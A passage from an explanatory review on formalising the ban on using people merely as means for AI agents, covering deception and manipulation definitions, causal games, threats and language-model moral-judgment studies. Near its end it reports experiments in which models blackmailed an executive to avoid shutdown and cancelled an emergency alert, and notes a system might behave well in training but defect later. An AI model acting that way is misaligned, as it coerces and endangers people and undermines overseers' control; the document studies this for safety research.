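Impact penalties can also discourage damage that nobody thought to describe. Turner and colleagues imagine a factory robot whose designers gave it the wrong reward, so it goes to the wrong place and breaks expensive equipment. The robot uses nobody as a means, and a list of people and their interests might not include the equipment. But breaking it would make many other goals harder to achieve, so the robot would receive a penalty. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues want agents to consider their effects on waterways and the climate as well.

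A designer can combine the two approaches by first removing every plan that uses someone merely as a means and then applying a harm penalty to the rest. With λ at 2, the purchasing agent would reject the sham tender, with or without a refund. It would place the bulk order and pay Bea 3 for the delay.

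## Trade, rivalry, deception and threats among several agents

Kant's prohibition cannot simply forbid an agent to intend other people's actions. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and intends every step it needs, from acquiring the beans to running the espresso machine. If a barista runs the machine instead, by the same reasoning the robot intends the barista's work, but ordering a coffee wrongs nobody. Buyers likewise intend sellers to sell, and teachers intend pupils to learn.

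Some researchers have nevertheless proposed treating all intentional influence on people as manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) object that this would rule out useful systems. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is useless unless it changes what its students believe, and students may well ask for that influence. The purchasing agent intends Bea to bid in the honest tender as much as in the sham one, so a usable rule needs another condition to distinguish them.

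### Influence diagrams with several decision-makers

A program that applies such a condition needs a model in which Bea makes her own choices. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) builds one, called a *causal game*, from Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams. The usual way to solve a causal game is to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

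In their main example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees the worker's education but not their temperament. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 if they are hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard-working applicant, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one and loses 1 if it rejects a hard-working one. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm hires people without degrees. In another, everybody goes because the firm hires all graduates and is less likely to hire anyone else.

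The effect of an intervention depends on whether the other agents know about it when they choose their policies. If someone forces the worker to go to university after the firm has settled its hiring policy, the worker's expected payoff ranges from −1.5 to 3.5, depending on how that policy treats graduates. If instead a lottery sends half of all workers to university, and the firm knows this before it chooses a policy, a degree is no longer evidence of temperament. The firm therefore hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − ½ × 1.5 = 4.25.

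*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) gives a set of basic interventions from which a modeller can build more complicated ones, including cases where agents learn of a change at different times. This matters for Bea because she sees the agent's request, which looks the same in both tenders, but not the policy behind it.

### Scoring a plan without the other person's response

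One way to stop an agent from exploiting Bea's choice is to give it no credit for anything it achieves through her. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective scores an action as

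EU(action, with the delicate variable as it would be under a default action).

An agent trained on this score has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate variable.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and earns 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is delicate, so it scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, and it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route.

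They say that the agent should not use the person's position as a means. But in the terms used so far, the person is an obstacle, since the path would be open if the person did not exist. A path-specific objective removes the incentive whether the person is a means or an obstacle, so it is broader than a ban on use.

The method also does not prevent side effects. In a simulated recommender system, users become more interested in the topics the system shows them. Treating their preferences as delicate slowed this drift without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method is safe only where a system is unlikely to do damage unintentionally.

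Suppose the designer makes Bea's bid the delicate variable. The default action is to send no request, so the agent scores every plan as if she did not bid. The sham tender is then worth −1, because the agent pays the cost of asking and gets no discount. Unfortunately, the honest tender is also worth −1, so the agent does nothing or places the bulk order, which is still worth 9.

### Deception

The obvious difference between the tenders is that only the sham deceives Bea. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward developed with Tom Everitt and others in *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023). One agent deceives another about a statement if

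1. it intentionally causes the other's decision,
2. the other falsely believes the statement, and
3. it does not believe the statement itself.

"Intentionally" means roughly what it means in the guarantee test. An agent believes a statement if it acts as it would had it observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement was false. Bea bids just as she would if she had proof that the contract was real, and she would not bid if she had proof that it wasn't. The purchasing agent intends her to bid and knows that there is no contract, so it deceives her. The honest tender involves no deception because the contract is real.

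Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of preventing deception in small games. In one game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and an attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gains 2 if it avoids an attack and another 1 if it does what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The defender does best by always defending, and the attacker by attacking only if the defender retreats. So when the defender is weak, the attacker doesn't attack because it falsely believes the defender is strong. The weak defender intends to prevent the attack, since it would retreat if the attacker were certain not to attack, so its behavior counts as deception.

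A path-specific objective that left out the defender's effect on the attacker produced an honest defender. So did *shielding*, in which a monitor checks each proposed policy for deception and keeps the last safe policy if the new one fails the check.

In the other game, one player knows a number and sends a signal to a second player, who bets on the number. The first player usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. The path-specific agent learned nothing, because it could earn only by influencing the second player. The shielded agent learned to report the number honestly. Sahbane and colleagues note that a path-specific objective of this kind also stops an agent from persuading, teaching or coordinating with people.

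Shielding would suit the purchasing agent better, since it could reject the sham tender and keep the honest one. But the monitor in these experiments checked every possible situation in a single-round game, and it needed a safe policy to start from. Neither the exhaustive check nor the safe starting policy would be easy to arrange for real negotiations.

Other researchers leave intention out of the definition of deception. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects, as a signal that systematically causes false beliefs and changes what the receiver does in the sender's favour. This definition makes deception easier to detect, and the paper presents it as a complement to those based on intention. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* points out that a language model may repeat a common misconception simply because its training made that answer likely. Broad definitions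 are useful for classifying risks, but they do not distinguish repeating a misconception in this way from choosing an answer *because* it misleads. Kant's prohibition needs that distinction, since an agent that misleads Bea by accident is not using her mistake. The field has not settled on a definition. Starace and colleagues report that 39% of the 18 papers in their review of deceptive algorithms in games did not formally define deception.

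### Manipulation

People can also exploit each other without causing false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of which really happened. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, which they describe along four axes:

- incentives: whether influencing people increases the reward a system gets in training
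- intent: whether the system behaves as if it were planning that influence
- covertness: how far people are unaware of it
- harm: whether it leaves them worse off.

Carroll and colleagues do not combine these into one definition, because each is hard to measure and some may not be necessary. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by exploiting people's inertia, but it is not clearly harmful. They do think covertness is probably required, because someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not.

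Covertness is difficult to establish because asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may itself prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. An example from Ward and colleagues suggests one way this could happen. A recommender gets a reward of 1 whenever a user watches something. The user will watch their preferred genre, comedy or drama, and anything addictive, so the system does equally well by matching their taste or by showing them addictive content. A user could know exactly how an addictive feed works and still be unable to stop watching.

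Researchers also disagree about whether threats count as manipulation. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts pressure as manipulation, as when a chatbot threatens to stop talking to a user who does not do what it wants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes manipulation, which gets around a person's ability to reason, from coercion, which restricts their options. The label matters little for a rule against using others merely as means, as long as one of the rule's conditions covers threats.

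### A disclosure test

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them, and studies an interface that exposes such tactics during a conversation. Before a plan goes ahead, a checker could similarly test whether the other person would act the same way if they knew the agent's policy.

None of the works above proposes this as a test for Kant's prohibition. It is an original suggestion, which borrows Hammond and colleagues' distinction between changes that other agents know about and changes that they don't. The test applies to each person whose action the agent intends, and a plan passes if

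what they do, given what they now believe = what they would do if they knew the agent's policy.

To apply this to Bea, suppose a contract is worth 12 to her and she has a one in three chance of winning it in the honest tender, even though the agent may show her bid to its supplier. Bidding costs her 3, so she can expect to gain 12/3 − 3 = 1, and she would bid even if she knew the agent's policy. In the sham tender she would be certain to lose 3, so she would not bid. If showing her bid to the supplier cut her chance of winning to one in six, she would expect to lose 1 and would not bid in the honest tender either, so it would fail too.

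The test can also serve as a score. Instead of holding Bea's bid at "none", the agent assumes that she responds as she would if she knew its policy. Suppose the honest tender, like the other plans, is ordinarily worth 9:

| Plan | Ordinary score | Score with no bid from Bea | Score if Bea knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk order | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sham tender | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Honest tender | 9 | −1 | 9 |

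The last column is not a path-specific objective, because the assumed value depends on what the agent does, which Farquhar and colleagues do not allow. The agent therefore still has an incentive to influence Bea, but it can gain from her only through policies that would work if she knew about them.

The disclosure test is more lenient than the definition of deception. In the game with the weak defender, nine defenders in ten are strong, so an attacker that knew the defender always defends would still do best not to attack. The bluff therefore passes the test, much as poker players accept that their opponents bluff. The test is too lenient with the addictive feed if the user would keep watching after learning how the feed works.

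### Threats and the no-threat baseline

A threat also passes. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. The threat works only because Bob knows her policy. Carroll and colleagues explain that coercion leaves the victim's ability to decide intact. Bob chooses rationally among options that Alice has made worse.

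The test therefore needs a second condition, which covers what happens to someone who refuses. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the threatened act as one that harms the other side and that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in carrying out. This suggests a *no-threat baseline*, also an original addition to the test. Anyone who refuses must end up no worse off than if the agent had been unable to influence their choice. If Alice could not influence Bob, she would keep her $100, so her threat fails. Both tenders meet this condition because Bea can decline either request without loss. An honest warning also meets it. If the supplier says that prices will rise in May, and would raise them anyway, the warning leaves a customer who ignores it no worse off.

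Ordinary bargaining is harder to classify. Suppose the purchasing agent tells its supplier that it will buy from Bea unless the price falls. Bea is slightly more expensive, so an agent with no hope of a discount would have stayed with the supplier. A supplier who refuses and loses the order is worse off than in the baseline, so the agent's remark counts as a threat under the condition. Most people would say customers may buy from someone else. For the condition to permit this, the baseline would have to be what the supplier is entitled to, and someone would have to list those entitlements.

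*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) takes a step in that direction by setting two minimum conditions for permissible interactions. An interaction must not take away a person's last way of living with an acceptable level of basic capabilities, such as health and control over their surroundings. It must also leave them, for each of the best life plans they had before, an option that is at least as good by their own values. Alice's threat could violate the second condition, since Bob can no longer run his business in peace. But opening a better bakery next door to a man whose life's ambition is to run his own could also violate it, even though nobody owes him customers.

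A threat must also be credible. Once Bob has refused, the advertisements would cost Alice $100 and gain her nothing, so she has no reason to run them unless she committed to them in advance. Hammond and colleagues show how to divide a causal game into smaller games, which helps rule out threats that an agent would not carry out. An AI agent may be able to make a binding threat more easily than a person can if others can inspect its policy.

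Oesterheld and colleagues try to make threats less damaging. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements that would hurt Bob unless his AI agent gives up a market. Bob can give his agent a *surrogate goal*, which is to care as much about Alice burning the $100 as about her spending it on advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and if Bob's agent refuses, Bob loses nothing. They tested this with language models on 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate. Fine-tuning the model worked much better than instructing it. So did having the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to that in a separate prompt, and this method had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. A surrogate goal protects Bob from harm, but it does not stop Alice from using him, because she can still pressure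 his agent into giving up the market.

### Surprise parties, rivals and desperate buyers

The disclosure test rules out lying to your sister-in-law to keep her from spoiling your wife's surprise party, because she would act differently if she knew about the party. One could instead ask whether she would want the plan to go ahead if she knew all about it. She probably would, while Bea would not want the sham to go ahead. But this test depends on what people would approve of rather than what they would do, and an agent may be too ready to assume that others approve.

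*Beneficent Intelligence* has stricter conditions for overriding someone's choice for their own good. In its example, a man deep in conversation steps onto the wrong train and his friend pulls him off. The friend knows what the man would choose if informed, the man is missing a fact that matters, there is no time to tell him, and being pulled off is less bad for him than the mistake would be. These conditions might also excuse the lie to the witness whom a criminal would otherwise kill. They do not cover the case of your sister-in-law, because the party is for your wife's benefit.

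Fair competition raises a different problem, since rivals are entitled to some secrets. A tennis player who knew where her opponent was about to serve would stand somewhere else, so his serve would fail a strict disclosure test. An honest tender in which the agent keeps its highest acceptable price secret would also fail, because Bea would ask for more if she knew that price.

A looser test requires only that the other person would still take part. The tennis player would still play, and Bea would still enter the honest tender but not the sham. However, this test also permits some lies. If the agent invents a rival offer to make Bea cut her price, the lie could pass because she might have bid anyway, at a higher price. Someone still has to decide which secrets and bluffs are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues report that even financial regulation lacks a consistent rationale for which trading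 practices are legal.

Selling overpriced water to a desperately thirsty person meets both conditions. The buyer knows exactly what the seller is doing, and refusing leaves him no worse off than if the seller had never come. *Beneficent Intelligence* does not settle the case either, because its first condition does not apply to people already below the minimum. For them, the paper requires only that the interaction not worsen their access to basic capabilities. Forbidding the sale would require a separate standard for fair terms, as it would on Kleingeld's account.

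| Case | Would they act the same if they knew the policy? | Does refusing leave them worse off than the baseline? | Verdict one would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham tender | No | No | Forbid |
| Honest tender with no secrets | Yes | No | Permit |
| Honest tender with a secret price limit | No, but she would still take part | No | Permit |
| Alice's threat | Yes | Yes | Forbid |
| Surprise party | No | No | Disputed |
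| Tennis match | No, but she would still take part | No | Permit |
| Overpriced water | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Addictive feed | Perhaps | No | Forbid |

### Agents that shape what others learn

Learning agents can exploit each other without lying or making threats. In *opponent shaping*, an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what other agents learn. Suppose Bea's firm uses a program that learns from experience how much to charge. For a month, the purchasing agent buys only when the price is very low, so the program learns to charge very little. The agent then places its large orders.

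If low prices had been guaranteed anyway, the agent would not have turned down the earlier offers, so by the guarantee test it intends what the program learns. The disclosure test is harder to apply because a program that only reacts to past sales has no beliefs about the buyer's policy, so we cannot ask what it would do if those beliefs were correct. It makes more sense to ask what Bea would have done if she had known the policy, and she would probably have switched the program off.

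Shaping can also help everyone. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) steer a whole group by giving extra guidance to one member. For example, telling one self-driving car to yield at a critical moment may help the cars around it coordinate. The researchers tested the method in simulated environments and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. An operator could use a similar method to steer a group for the operator's own benefit, so we cannot tell from the technique alone whether anyone is wrongly using the others.

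The same is true of rewards for social influence, which researchers have used to encourage cooperation. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures influence by how one agent's actions change its teammates' policies. In its example, one player steps on a key that opens a lock, which makes a second player more certain to take the newly opened path. The first player can get credit for reducing the second's uncertainty. But a threat that leaves Bob with only one acceptable option also makes his choice more certain. A designer who rewarded this kind of influence would need something like the no-threat baseline to avoid rewarding coercion.

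Copies of a single system might avoid these problems by choosing together. *Kant-Q* (2026) trains agents to ask which action each would want all of them to take, which economists call *Kantian equilibrium*. This method suits a fleet of identical agents that share a resource, but assumes that all the agents have the same available actions and reason the same way. The purchasing agent and Bea have different roles, and a single agent that always defects breaks the assumption. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) notes that the connection to Kant's ideas is quite loose. The method draws on his universal-law formula and does not test whether one agent uses another.

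### Use through a chain of agents

Companies increasingly use AI agents that delegate work to other agents. Suppose the purchasing agent tells an assistant program to get a bid from Bea without mentioning that it will never accept one. The assistant believes the contract is real, so it does not deceive her, and the purchasing agent never contacts her. A checker that examined each program separately might therefore pass both.

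The checker can avoid this by putting both programs in one diagram. Once we fix the assistant's policy, its decision becomes an ordinary variable. A path then runs from the purchasing agent's instruction, through the assistant's decision and Bea's bid, to the discount. If Bea's bid were certain to arrive, the purchasing agent would not instruct the assistant, so it intends her bid. For the disclosure test, we must then determine what Bea would do if she knew both the purchasing agent's policy and the assistant's.

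An agent's intentions still depend on its own model of the world. If the purchasing agent only tells the assistant to "put pressure on the supplier" and its model does not include Bea, it does not intend anything she does. If the assistant then comes up with the sham on its own, the assistant is using her, not the purchasing agent.

The use may disappear altogether if the company divides the work further. One program could pick firms to invite, another could write the requests, and a third could show any bids to the supplier. None of them would need a model in which Bea's bid leads to a discount. Ward and colleagues let a diagram represent either an agent's beliefs or how the world really works, and here a checker would need a diagram of how the world works. The checker could treat all the programs as a single agent with the company's goal and test whether that agent would still send the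 requests if Bea's bid were certain to arrive.

### Who counts as someone else

Every test so far requires the designer to first list the people an agent might use. This is true of the models that Lindner and Bentzen use and of Hammond and colleagues' causal games. Someone missing from the list cannot count as used, whatever the agent does to them.

*Beneficent Intelligence* states that its "agents" are human beings, and for simplicity it considers only competent adults. It largely leaves open whose interactions to account for, but it would give priority to people society has historically underserved. It also covers people who do not use a system themselves, such as an older woman whose children install a surveillance device in her home. Bea is in a similar position because the purchasing agent belongs to another company.

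It is harder to say whether the prohibition protects other AI agents. Sahbane and colleagues adopt a definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Bea's pricing program would probably qualify, because it would charge different prices if customers responded differently. This definition helps predict what a system will do, but it does not settle whether anyone can wrong the system. Kant's prohibition protects beings that can reason and set their own ends, and a system can adapt its behaviour without being able to do either.

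Whether AI agents count as persons makes little difference in most commercial cases, because they act for people. If the purchasing agent sends its sham request to a program that prepares Bea's bids, it still uses Bea, since she pays for the work and wants the contract. The question matters more when no person stands behind the other agent, or when a company gives work to its own programs. If those programs counted as persons, the purchasing agent might have to tell its assistant why it wanted a bid from Bea before asking for help. Otherwise, it could mislead the assistant as long as it did not use Bea or anyone else through the assistant.

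## Whether the distinction can be learned

All of these tests depend on hand-built models. A developer might avoid building them by training a system on examples of human judgment. This could work only if people's judgments reflect whether a plan uses someone, and if training picks up that feature rather than another that usually occurs with it.

### What people respond to

In a web survey that Marc Hauser and colleagues published in 2007, about 85% of people would allow turning the trolley onto the side track, and about 12% would allow pushing the man off the footbridge. This gap is weak evidence that people object to using someone as a means, because the push also involves physical contact and a victim who was in no danger. The survey also has a better-matched pair of cases, in which the trolley goes onto a loop and kills one man. About 56% would allow this if his body stops the trolley,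 and about 72% if a heavy object behind him stops it.

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) put the side-track, loop and footbridge cases to 70,000 people in 42 countries. Approval was 81%, 72% and 51%.

Joshua Greene and colleagues (2009) studied what they called *personal force*, which is present when the agent's own muscles move the victim. About 31% of participants approved of pushing the man off the footbridge so that his body would stop the trolley, but about 63% approved of using a remote switch to drop him through a trapdoor for the same purpose.

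| Comparison | What mainly changes | Approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with a heavy object, then loop with only the man (Hauser) | Whether his body is the means | 72% to 56% | 16 points |
| Side track, then loop (Awad) | Whether his body is the means, and the layout | 81% to 72% | 9 points |
| Trapdoor, then push (Greene) | Personal force | 63% to 31% | 32 points |
| Loop, then footbridge (Awad) | Personal force, and several other things | 72% to 51% | 21 points |

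People seem to care whether the victim is used as a means, but personal force makes a bigger difference to their judgments. Greene and colleagues found that personal force mattered only when the harm was a means, so a learner could not isolate the means distinction just by subtracting the effect of personal force.

The loop case is a problem for training a system on majority opinion. It separates using a person from pushing them better than the footbridge case does, and most people approve of turning the trolley in it. A system trained on their judgments would learn that it may kill one person as a means of saving five, provided that it doesn't push anyone.

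Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their definition of intention on 100 people, each of whom judged 11 versions of the side-track case. In every version, a man called Hank threw the switch. Depending on the version, each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible and whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track.

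Since an observer does not know what Hank wants, the program draws possible desires at random and works out what he would do under each. It keeps the draws in which he throws the switch, and the share of these in which he means to kill someone is the probability that he intended harm. It then predicts

permissibility = 0.8 × f(1 − probability of intended harm) + 0.2 × g(lives saved − lives lost),

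where f and g are S-shaped curves running from 0 to 1. When Hank saves five and kills one, a 5% chance that he intended harm gives a permissibility of 0.84, and a 50% chance gives 0.31.

These predictions fit the answers very closely (R = 0.97). Participants were most inclined to think Hank meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he turned the trolley towards his brother. The experiment is good evidence that people infer motives from bad trades and judge accordingly. But all 11 versions had the same layout, in which nobody's body stops the trolley, so the experiment does not test whether people object to using someone. For the loop, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier findings by Mikhail.

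### Built-in rules or learned ones

Most of the people in Hauser's survey who judged two cases differently could not give an adequate reason for the difference. Mikhail compares this to grammar. Speakers follow rules they cannot state, and children acquire those rules from thin evidence. He argues by analogy that people are born with some moral rules too, including something like double effect.

Applying such a rule requires knowing what an agent intended, which is often unclear from the facts of a case. For example, turning a trolley saves people and kills someone, but those facts alone don't establish which effect the agent intended. In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie propose that people start with a *good intention prior*. If an action has a good effect and a bad one, people presume that the agent intended the good effect and not the bad one, unless they learn otherwise.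 Experiments with adults and preschool children support this. Levine and colleagues leave open whether the presumption is innate or children develop it from simpler cases, in which an act only helps or only hinders someone.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues argue that children can learn quite specific rules from a handful of examples, because examples that all fit a narrow rule are more likely if that rule is the true one. They mainly apply this to the difference between doing harm and allowing it, but the same reasoning applies to a buyer. Suppose rule A forbids lying to bidders and rules out 10 of the buyer's possible plans. Rule B forbids using anyone without their consent and rules out 40 plans, including those 10. If a teacher picks examples at random from whatever the true rule forbids, the chance of picking any given lie is 1/10 under A and 1/40 under B. Three examples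 that are all lies therefore favour A by 4³ = 64 to 1.

If the teacher meant B, a learner in this position has reasoned well but still has the wrong rule. One example of a threat, which involves no lie, would rule out A. So if Nichols is right, a machine might learn the distinction as people do, but only from examples that vary in the right ways. If Mikhail is right, people bring something to the task that a machine would lack, so the same examples might not be enough for the machine.

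The good intention prior would not settle Bea's case. It implies that the purchasing agent intended the discount and not her loss, which is correct in both the bulk order and the sham tender. But it can't show whether the agent intended her bid, because a bid is neither good nor bad in itself.

### Early tests of language models

Two studies of older language models tried to separate using someone as a means from the features that accompany it. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 62 moral stories from psychology papers. Experts recorded several features of each story, including whether the harm was a means or a side effect and, separately, whether the agent used personal force. Twenty-five people judged each story. GPT-4's verdict (yes, no or ambiguous) matched theirs on 42% of the stories, the highest rate of any model tested. The models also weighed the features quite differently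 from people.

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, started from causal graphs instead. In one graph, the action causes the harm, which leads to the good outcome. In the other, the action causes the harm and the good outcome separately. They used GPT-4 to turn these graphs into 50 scenarios, each with eight versions that varied whether the harm was a means, whether it was avoidable, and whether the agent acted or failed to prevent someone else from acting. A hundred people rated versions of ten scenarios with mild harms, since severe harm can hide the effects of the other factors.

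| Change | Effect on permissibility | Effect on perceived intention |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means instead of a side effect | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| Harm is avoidable instead of inevitable | −0.24 | +0.33 |

GPT-4 and Claude 2 shifted in the same directions. But GPT-4 could not reliably keep means and side effects distinct when it wrote both versions in response to a single request, so Fränken and colleagues requested each version separately.

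Even then, the items may not contain the distinction. In one of them, an architect called Noor renovates a park. In the version labelled "means", the renovation requires closing the park for a while "as a means to improve some of the park's facilities", and the closure disappoints the residents. The facilities would improve just the same if the residents had all moved away, so by Thomson's disappearance test Noor uses nobody. The label may rest largely on the phrase "as a means to", and a system trained on many such items could learn to react to that phrase.

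### Current models

Later models mostly reproduce the familiar pattern of approving the switch and rejecting the push. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and six others. Seven would turn the trolley, and Mistral's model declined to choose. Six rejected the push, Mistral's again declined, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would push because the numbers were the same. Claude's stated reason for refusing was that the push used a person as an instrument.

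*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 scenarios. All five approved of diverting the trolley in the switch case. The models disagreed on 21 scenarios, including versions of the footbridge case, and their agreement on those 21 was close to chance. When the models reasoned before answering, their verdicts changed on 1% to 9% of the scenarios. The ethical theory they claimed to apply changed more often, on 9% to 19%. A model's stated principles are therefore poor evidence of what determined its verdict.

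Madur also warns that the models' training data almost certainly included discussions of the classic cases. A model that approves of the switch and rejects the push may be repeating answers about trolleys from philosophy textbooks, which would give it no basis for judging sham tenders.

Wording can matter more than the case itself. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked four older OpenAI models about the footbridge in four ways, 100 times each. The original question names the problem without describing it and asks "Should I" push. The figures are the percentages of answers in favour of pushing:

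| Model | Original question | "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | Case described in full | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

None of these changes affects whether the man on the bridge is a means. Many of the low figures for o3 and o3-mini reflect refusals to answer, which Himmelreich attributes to safety training rather than a moral view. In the switch case, GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although he had changed neither the model version nor the question.

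### A principle or an aversion

Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, offer a simpler explanation of why models reject the push. They suspect that safety training has taught the models to avoid producing text that resembles harm. They tested ten small and medium-sized models on 90 dilemmas, with and without an explicit list of priorities. All ten pulled the switch in more than 90% of runs, but nine mostly refused to push, even when the instructions required them to minimize the number of people harmed.

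One of their other cases supports this suspicion. In an overcrowded lifeboat, throwing one person overboard would save five. The models stopped following the instructions here, just as they did when a surgeon could save five patients by taking one person's organs. The surgeon needs the victim. The people in the lifeboat do not, because if he had never boarded, the boat would not be overcrowded. He is an obstacle, and throwing him out may be terribly wrong, but it does not use him. A model that objected specifically to use would have a reason to treat the two cases differently, while one that avoided direct violence would refuse both. (A model could of course hold both objections.)

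Stating the priorities in the prompt helped only partly. In 14% to 27% of the combinations of dilemma and priorities, depending on the model, the model's usual choice was wrong whether or not the prompt stated the priorities. One model, told to put human safety above that of robots, chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots, on the grounds that the robots could rescue people later.

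The reasons that models give are hard to interpret too. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) classified models' reasoning on 640 self-driving-car dilemmas. Models appealed more to duties when reasoning before a decision, and more to outcomes when explaining it afterwards. The paper's scheme has eight kinds of duty-based reason, such as treating people equally, obeying the law and protecting the vulnerable, but none is about using anyone. A model can therefore score as strongly duty-based without considering Kant's prohibition.

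*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) argues that models may also agree with people about which acts are wrong while attributing different motives to the agent. This discrepancy is serious for a rule about using others, since the motive determines what counts as a means.

Researchers can look inside a model for a component that responds to moral content, but here too they may find one that responds to something that only accompanies it. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that completes a sentence about stealing medicine for a dying child with "justified" or "wrong". A component that shifts the answer might respond to morality, to rules in general, including etiquette, or to a word in the sentence. The paper adds control sentences about non-moral rules and applies them to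 14 models. On a scale from 0 to 3, annotators rated the moral sentences 2.8 for moral content and the controls 0.2. Researchers looking for a component that detects when someone is being used would need similar controls, which describe equal harm in similar words but in which nobody is used.

### What models do

A model that condemns using people in an essay question may still do it when pursuing a goal. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic had 16 models from several companies manage email for a fictional firm. In one experiment, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

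This is a clear case of use, and it fails the no-threat baseline, because the model's plan depends on the executive cancelling the shutdown and it threatens him to make him do so. The answer Neuman and colleagues received that pushing a man off a bridge would wrongly treat him as an instrument came from Claude Opus 4.1, a slightly later version of one of the worst offenders. The versions and situations differ, so this is only suggestive, but it shows why a developer should not infer a model's conduct from its answers about trolleys.

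In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room, and many models canceled the alert that would have brought help. Here the executive was an obstacle to the model's goal, not a means to it, so the two experiments together suggest a willingness to harm people in pursuit of a goal, whether by using them or by getting them out of the way.

To test whether models treat using someone as a means differently from other harm, an experimenter would need a matched version of the blackmail scenario in which the executive suffers the same exposure as a side effect. For example, the model could save itself by forwarding a batch of files to an administrator, knowing that the files would reveal the affair to the whole company. If models forwarded the files as often as they resorted to blackmail, their behavior would not show that they draw the distinction. Both versions would also need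 to give the model the same chance of success, since it might prefer blackmail only because it works better.

### Learning a constraint from demonstrations

A developer could show a system how conscientious people act instead of asking people for verdicts. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2020) assume that the learner knows what the demonstrators want. The learner predicts which rewarding options they would choose, and infers that the ones they never take are forbidden.

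Suppose the bulk order, the sham tender and the honest tender are each worth 9 to a human buyer. Without a constraint, she would choose each a third of the time, and the chance of ten deals without a sham would be (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. If a constraint rules out shams and she splits her choices evenly between the other two plans, any particular record of ten sham-free deals is (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as without one. Ten sham-free deals are therefore good evidence that *something* keeps her from running shams.

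Her record fits several explanations equally well. She may refuse to use people without their consent, or she may refuse only to lie. She may be following a company policy about tenders. Or she may dislike paperwork, in which case there is no constraint and the learner has misjudged what she wants. These explanations imply different choices about threats, bluffs and refunded shams.

Ordinary demonstrations also cannot distinguish a constraint from a large penalty. If the buyer assigned a penalty of 50 to running a sham, she would avoid shams in every deal worth 9, just as she would under a constraint. The difference would appear only when she expected a sham to gain her over 50 more than the best alternative, and a conscientious buyer may never face such a deal while anyone is recording her. A system that learned the penalty would behave well in training but run a sham when the expected gain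 was large enough.

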